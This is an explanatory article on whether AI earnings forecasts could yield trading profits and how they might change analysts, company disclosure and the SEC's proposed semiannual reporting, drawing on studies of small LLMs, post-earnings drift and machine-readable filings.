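Smaller models may understand earnings announcements poorly. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote artificial announcements in which she could reverse one feature at a time: whether EPS beat the consensus, whether the commentary sounded upbeat or gloomy, or whether the shares had risen or fallen over the previous 20 days. The commentary contained no facts. She asked six models, with 0.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, to forecast the next move in the share price.

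In five of the six models, the tone and the recent price trend each affected the forecast more than the earnings surprise did. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5-7B. Changing a miss to a beat raised its score for a positive answer by 87 percentage points, compared with about ten points each for tone and trend. Part of the problem was that four of the models struggled with simple comparison. When Khaybullina asked them directly whether a company had beaten the consensus, they were right only 51% to 64% of the time. Her announcements had no real share prices attached, so the experiment can't show which model would have made money. It does suggest that a cheap model may give a more positive forecast because executives sound cheerful.

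### Why guidance often matters more

A single quarter's profit is a small part of what a share is worth. At 20 times annual profit, a share in a company that earns $1.00 per share each quarter costs $80, so one quarter's profit is 1.25% of the price. If the company earns an extra five cents per share once, the share should be worth about five cents more, or 0.06%. If investors conclude from its guidance that it will earn an extra five cents every quarter from now on, the share should be worth $4 more, or 5%.

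Some large moves in 2026 fit this pattern. In January, UnitedHealth's shares fell by nearly 20% after the health insurer warned of its first revenue decline in decades, *Fortune* reported. The magazine reported the same week that General Motors had written down $7.6 billion on its electric-vehicle business while its market value rose by about the same amount. Investors apparently treated the loss as past or already known.

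In August, the chipmaker Nvidia issued its first year-ahead forecast, predicting 70% growth, according to *Fortune*. Its shares rose 7.63% overnight (Edwards, 2026, *Nvidia stock up 7.63% overnight after blockbuster earnings call*). Nvidia had also doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the forecast.

Verizon is an example of how guidance could spoil a trade based on a good Samaya forecast. Samaya correctly predicted that revenue would be lower than analysts expected, which might have led an investor to sell the shares short. But Verizon also beat the consensus on EPS and raised its guidance, so the investor could easily have lost money.

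### Trading on analysts' errors

If analysts are too optimistic about some companies and investors believe them, those companies' shares should be too expensive and do badly later. Van Binsbergen and colleagues tested this using the gap between analysts' forecasts and those from the researchers' random forest. Each month from 1986 to 2019, they averaged the gap over several forecast horizons, divided it by the share price and sorted companies into five groups. Shares in the group with the least optimistic analysts returned 1.32% a month on average, while those in the group with the most optimistic analysts lost 0.14%. Buying the first group and shorting the second would have earned 1.46% a month before costs.

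Some of that return could be a reward for risk or reflect other known patterns, such as differences between large and small companies. An excess return, or alpha, of 1.54% a month remained after adjusting for five such factors.

This result is probably wrong, because the alpha disappeared when Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa removed the look-ahead bias. Other machine learning models, and combinations of them, didn't restore the alpha. Van Binsbergen and his co-authors found that an earlier strategy based on a linear model also had little or no ability left to predict returns after the 2000s.

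Even the original results gave limited support for trading on forecasts like Samaya's. In the regressions, errors in analysts' forecasts for the next quarter didn't significantly predict returns, while errors in forecasts for two quarters, three quarters and two years ahead did. The next-quarter errors did produce an alpha when the researchers sorted companies into groups. The researchers suggest that analysts put more effort into next-quarter forecasts, leaving less to correct. If that is right, a good forecast of next year's profit would be worth more than a good forecast of the quarter that has just ended.

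### Trading after the announcement

For decades, investors could apparently profit without forecasting earnings themselves. After a company beat the consensus, its shares tended to keep rising for weeks, and after a miss they tended to keep falling. This pattern, called post-earnings announcement drift, suggested that investors were slow to take in the news.

The drift has weakened or vanished at the kind of company *Fortune* tested. Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, found no drift in large stocks since 2006, and found that it had recently disappeared even in microcaps, the smallest stocks. Two studies published in 2025 reported that drift still exists, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?*. But when the UCLA economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam repeated one of the analyses with data from 2001 to 2024, the result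 depended on microcaps, which make up only about 3% of the market's value. The drift's t-statistic fell from 2.18 with all stocks to 1.43 without microcaps, and the usual threshold for ruling out chance is about 2.

Some drift may remain in some cases. *Retail Investor Horizon and Earnings Announcements* (2025) found two to three percentage points more drift over days 2 to 75 in stocks whose private investors tend to hold for a long time. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) found that the earnings surprise no longer predicted returns between the second and 61st day, but the wording of press releases and calls still did. The press-release wording predicted returns in the opposite direction, which suggests investors initially overreacted to it.

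Most of the adjustment is now extremely fast. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, studied after-hours trading in 50 heavily traded US stocks from 2008 to 2020. The share price jumped in more than 90% of sessions with an earnings announcement, compared with under 4% of those without one. They also simulated a trader who bought or sold immediately after the release, depending on the surprise, and closed the position at 6:30 that evening. The spread in the table is the gap between the buying and selling prices.

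| How the trader buys or sells | Mean return per trade, 2008–2020 | Significantly positive in 2016–2020? |
|---|---|---|
| At the first price after the release, with no costs | 1.80% | Yes |
| Halfway between the buying and selling prices | 1.50% | Yes |
| At the actual spread | 0.72% | No |
| At the actual spread, five seconds late | 0.41% | No |

Veneris (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about text. In more than 138,000 press releases from 2005 to 2023, the wording was as informative about the day's share-price move as the earnings surprise was, but prices fully reflected the wording by the time the market opened. A trader who saw a leaked release in advance would still have had an advantage.

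This makes a good forecast from before the release more valuable, because it is one of the few legal ways left to trade before the price moves. Trading costs needn't be a serious obstacle when investors trade shares in large companies. In about 93% of the announcements that Christensen and his co-authors studied, the price that evening was outside the bid-ask spread from before the release, so someone who had known which way the price would move could have covered the cost of the trade.

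### How to test for profits

*Fortune*'s test measured accuracy. A test of returns could use the same kind of forecasts, but it would also need share prices and a trading rule fixed in advance. For example, Samaya could forecast EPS for every company on a list before each release. The organizers would correct the consensus for its usual bias, subtract it from Samaya's forecast, and divide the difference by the share price to get a score. They would buy the half of the companies with the highest scores and short the other half, opening each trade at the last regular trading price before the release and closing it at the first one after.

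Buying and shorting equal amounts of stock would largely cancel out moves in the whole market. The organizers would then deduct spreads and the cost of borrowing shares. They should also run the same rule with a free alternative, such as Estimize's crowd forecasts, because an investor wouldn't pay Samaya for a profit they could make without it.

The test would have to be large. Under the same assumptions, and if the trades were independent, even an investor who knew every surprise in advance would need about 250 trades to have an 80% chance of making a statistically significant profit. An investor whose forecast had a correlation of 0.5 with the surprise would need about 1,000, which would take five years at 50 companies a season. Anyone with Roberts's spreadsheet could already look up the share prices for his 50 companies, but the average return would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage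 points, so it could easily be negative by chance even if the forecasts were valuable.

Any profit might also shrink as more investors used the forecasts. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that ChatGPT's assessments of news headlines could predict the next day's returns, especially for smaller companies and after bad news. But their theoretical model implies that prices will reflect information better as more investors use such tools. If several hedge funds traded on the same Samaya forecast for UPS, they would move its share price before the company reported earnings, and the last fund to trade might pay a price that already reflected the forecast.

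## What would accurate AI forecasts change for analysts and companies?

Roberts thinks accurate AI forecasts will be good for investors and less good for companies. If peer pressure and executives don't influence AI forecasts, companies may soon have to beat estimates that nobody has talked down. That would be a large change, since most S&P 500 companies now beat the consensus.

But an AI forecast becomes a target only if investors treat it as one. Bloomberg averages sell-side analysts' estimates, and Capital IQ doesn't accept computer-generated ones, so the consensus in the headlines could stay as low as it is now. A company could then beat the consensus and still disappoint investors who had paid for a higher AI forecast, as it does now when it misses the whisper number. If AI forecasts mainly replace the whisper number, companies may notice less change than Roberts expects, because share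 prices already reflect the usual beat.

### Talking down a model

Companies can still lower a model's forecast by sounding pessimistic in guidance and interviews, but a model trained on past results can learn to correct for this. Suppose a company expects to earn $1.10 a share each quarter and always issues guidance of $1.05. A model trained on many of its results will add five cents and forecast $1.10, so the low guidance gains the company nothing. If the company then lowers its guidance to $1.00, the model will still add five cents, and the company will beat the forecast of $1.05. Once the model learns to add ten cents instead, the company will have to lower its guidance further to beat the forecast.

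The model would learn slowly, because each company reports only four times a year and a new chief executive may be more or less cautious than the last. It could also overcorrect, for example by forecasting $1.05 when the company issues guidance of $1.00 because sales really have fallen. Low guidance would therefore probably work less well against such a model, but would still have some effect. This is conjecture based on how these models learn.

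Companies that can't lower the estimate may try harder to make their reported earnings meet it. The SEC cites a survey of 400 executives, published in 2005, in which 78% were willing to sacrifice some long-term value to smooth earnings. Companies could also stop giving guidance, since they gain less from low guidance if models correct for it. According to *Financial Forecasting*, an article by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 20% of S&P 500 companies issue guidance, down from about 50% in the early 2000s. AI forecasts could add to that decline, though they can't explain much of it.

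### Writing for machine readers

There is better evidence that companies change what they write when computers read it. In 2003, programs downloaded annual and quarterly filings from the SEC's system 360,861 times, or 39% of all downloads. By 2016 the number was about 165 million, or 78%. These figures come from *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a working paper by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang. Cao, Jiang and Yang also worked on the AI analyst that beat most human analysts at predicting share prices.

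The researchers used past machine downloads to estimate each company's expected machine readership. Companies with higher expected machine readership published filings that were easier for software to process, for example by tagging tables so that a program could recognize them. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability.

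Companies also changed their wording. Some programs judge a filing's tone by counting words from a list, and in 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for company reports. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers used fewer of the list's negative words, compared with near-synonyms that only an older, general Harvard dictionary counts as negative. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of machine downloads went with a 0.1 percentage point drop in the finance list's negative words, or 50 words in a 50,000-word filing.

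The change is small, but the comparison with synonyms makes it convincing. If these companies had just received better news after 2011, they should have used fewer negative words of both kinds. The researchers also analyzed recordings of conference calls from 2010 to 2016 and found that managers sounded more positive and excited at companies with more machine readers.

The published version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), adds a second event, the arrival of the language model BERT in 2018. BERT interprets words in context, so swapping a word for a synonym should mislead it less. Even so, its arrival supports the same link between machine readers and less negative filings. According to the paper, the link is stronger at companies that need outside finance, which gain more from sounding positive, and at companies with a lower risk of lawsuits.

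These companies made their filings sound better, whereas a company trying to lower estimates would do the opposite. If a cheerful filing leads a model to forecast higher earnings, the company has to beat a higher estimate. Small models may be especially prone to this, since tone affected most of the small models Khaybullina tested more than the earnings surprise did. A company that wanted both a high share price and a low target could try to sound cheerful about the next five years and gloomy about the next three months. The study makes it more plausible that companies would write this way for AI forecasters, but it doesn't show that they do.

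Companies may also publish less. *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Cao and Chen, 2025) describes how AI tools can infer a company's strategy and risks from material that once seemed harmless, such as job postings and earnings calls. A company worried about competitors might cut back on both, leaving forecasters with less information.

### When many investors use similar models

If investors switched from analysts' estimates to AI forecasts, the average of those forecasts would become a new consensus. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between forecasts. AI forecasts may share more errors than analysts' estimates do, because they draw on the same public documents and several may come from the same general model.

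If each of n forecasters has a typical error of s, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Some invented figures for groups of 20 show the effect:

| Group | Typical error of each forecaster | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10 cents | 0.5 | 7.2 cents |
| AI models, as accurate as the analysts | 10 cents | 0.9 | 9.5 cents |
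| AI models, more accurate | 7.6 cents | 0.9 | 7.2 cents |

In the last row, each model's error is about a quarter smaller than an analyst's, but the models' average is no better than the analysts' average. Anyone with forecasts from several AI systems for the same companies could measure the actual correlation between the systems' errors. If it is high, investors should keep the analysts' estimates and average them with the models', provided the two groups make different mistakes.

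Shared errors could also make stock prices more volatile, though this too is conjecture. An event that every model had failed to predict would surprise most investors at once, and they would all want to trade in the same direction.

AI forecasters also depend on research that people do. On earnings calls, analysts ask about matters that executives might not have raised, and a study cited by the SEC found that share prices respond to new information in the question session as well as in the prepared remarks. With fewer analysts on the call, the transcript a model reads would probably contain fewer good questions. If investors could buy an accurate forecast cheaply, they might also stop paying for customer surveys and industry research, which could make later forecasts worse.

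This has a limit, because scarce information is worth more to whoever still collects it, though that person may not share it. The SEC also cites a study of what happened when some sophisticated investors got access to satellite images of retailers. Those investors gained an advantage over others, the retailers' shares became harder to trade around earnings reports, and there was little sign that prices reflected the information any sooner. Accurate AI forecasts could have similar effects if only a few hedge funds can afford them.

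### The rest of an analyst's job

Forecasting the next quarter is a small part of what analysts do. They also model profits years ahead, arrange meetings between clients and executives, and advise clients on questions such as whether a new competitor is a serious threat.

The long-term models should matter more to investors, since one quarter's profit is only about 1% of what a typical share is worth. But Bradshaw and colleagues found that a random walk was more accurate on average than analysts at forecasting earnings two or three years ahead, so AI could compete with analysts there too. Meetings with executives and judgment about companies in unusual situations are harder to replace. Human analysts did better in those situations than the AI analyst that Cao and Jiang helped build.

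Banks can use AI in research, as Morgan Stanley does with Samaya's assistant, without letting it make the published forecast. Korn Ferry argues that AI has not yet made analysts' forecasts more accurate, because partway through the first-quarter season of 2026, total earnings were 12.3% above estimates, five points more than the long-term average. This is weak evidence, because an analyst with better tools may expect a company to earn $1.10 and still publish $1.00, for the same reasons that kept estimates low before AI. Korn Ferry's consultants also offer the opinion that AI is "definitely not there yet" in equity research but will improve quickly.

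It is unclear whether AI has reduced the number of analysts or how many companies they cover. Data firms record how many analysts publish estimates for each company, so a drop in coverage would be easy to see. Whether AI caused the drop would be harder to determine, because coverage also depends on how often companies report, and that may soon change.

### Fewer reports to forecast

Under the SEC's proposal, a company could replace its three quarterly reports with one semiannual report and would still file an annual report. The United States had a similar system from 1955 to 1970. The proposal doesn't affect earnings releases or calls. SEC Chair Atkins (2026) notes in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses Proposed Amendments for Semiannual Reporting* that companies already decide how often to issue or hold them.

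The rule was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms. By August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters had opposed the change, according to an Ohio State University tracker cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

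People who write to a regulator aren't a random sample, but a survey of nearly 4,000 members of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also found 62% against the change. Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) reports that figure and adds that the three remaining commissioners, all Republicans, appear to have the votes to approve the rule. Atkins replies that many critics have overlooked that the change is optional.

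How much forecasters would lose depends on which companies stop filing quarterly reports and whether those companies keep publishing quarterly results anyway. By the SEC's count, larger companies issue an earnings release with 92% of their periodic reports, and smaller companies with 56%. Keep It Quarterly, which campaigns against the proposal, says in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that Exxon Mobil supports the change and Eli Lilly expects to switch. But S&P Global reports that smaller companies are more likely to choose fewer reports. Few analysts follow those companies, so a model has the best chance of adding something there. If they stop filing quarterly and don't issue releases, the model will have less data.

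Forecasting errors last longer when companies report earnings less often. Suppose forecasters expect a company to earn $1.00 in each of two quarters, but higher costs reduce its earnings to $0.90 in each. If the company reports quarterly, they overestimate the first quarter by 10 cents and can then correct their forecast for the second. If it reports only every six months, they overestimate the half-year by 20 cents before they learn of the problem.

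Evidence from abroad is mostly consistent with this. In a study of 49 countries cited by the SEC, analysts' forecasts of annual earnings were more accurate where companies had to report quarterly. Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014, and companies that later stopped issuing them without voluntarily replacing them lost analyst coverage. The SEC warns against applying this directly to the United States, partly because many British statements had contained no sales or earnings figures. Another study it cites found that when companies report less often, investors turn to other sources, including competitors' results, but can't fully replace the missing information. AI could search those sources faster than people can, so its forecasts might lose less accuracy than analysts' forecasts would.

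A repeat of *Fortune*'s test would also be harder to score. For a company whose financial year ends in December, the semiannual report would cover January to June and the annual report the whole year. The third quarter, which Roberts used, would have no report of its own. Testers would have to compare Samaya's forecasts with figures from voluntary earnings releases, which don't need an outside accountant's review.

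If many companies published results only twice a year, a convincing test would take twice as long. Telling a 60% win rate from a coin toss takes about 190 independent cases. If 50 companies provide about 14.5 of these each season, the test takes 13 seasons, which is a little over three years with quarterly results and six and a half with half-yearly ones. The sample could also become biased if companies published optional quarterly results mainly when the news was good. More of the companies that reported would then beat the consensus, and a forecaster could win even more often by raising every estimate slightly.
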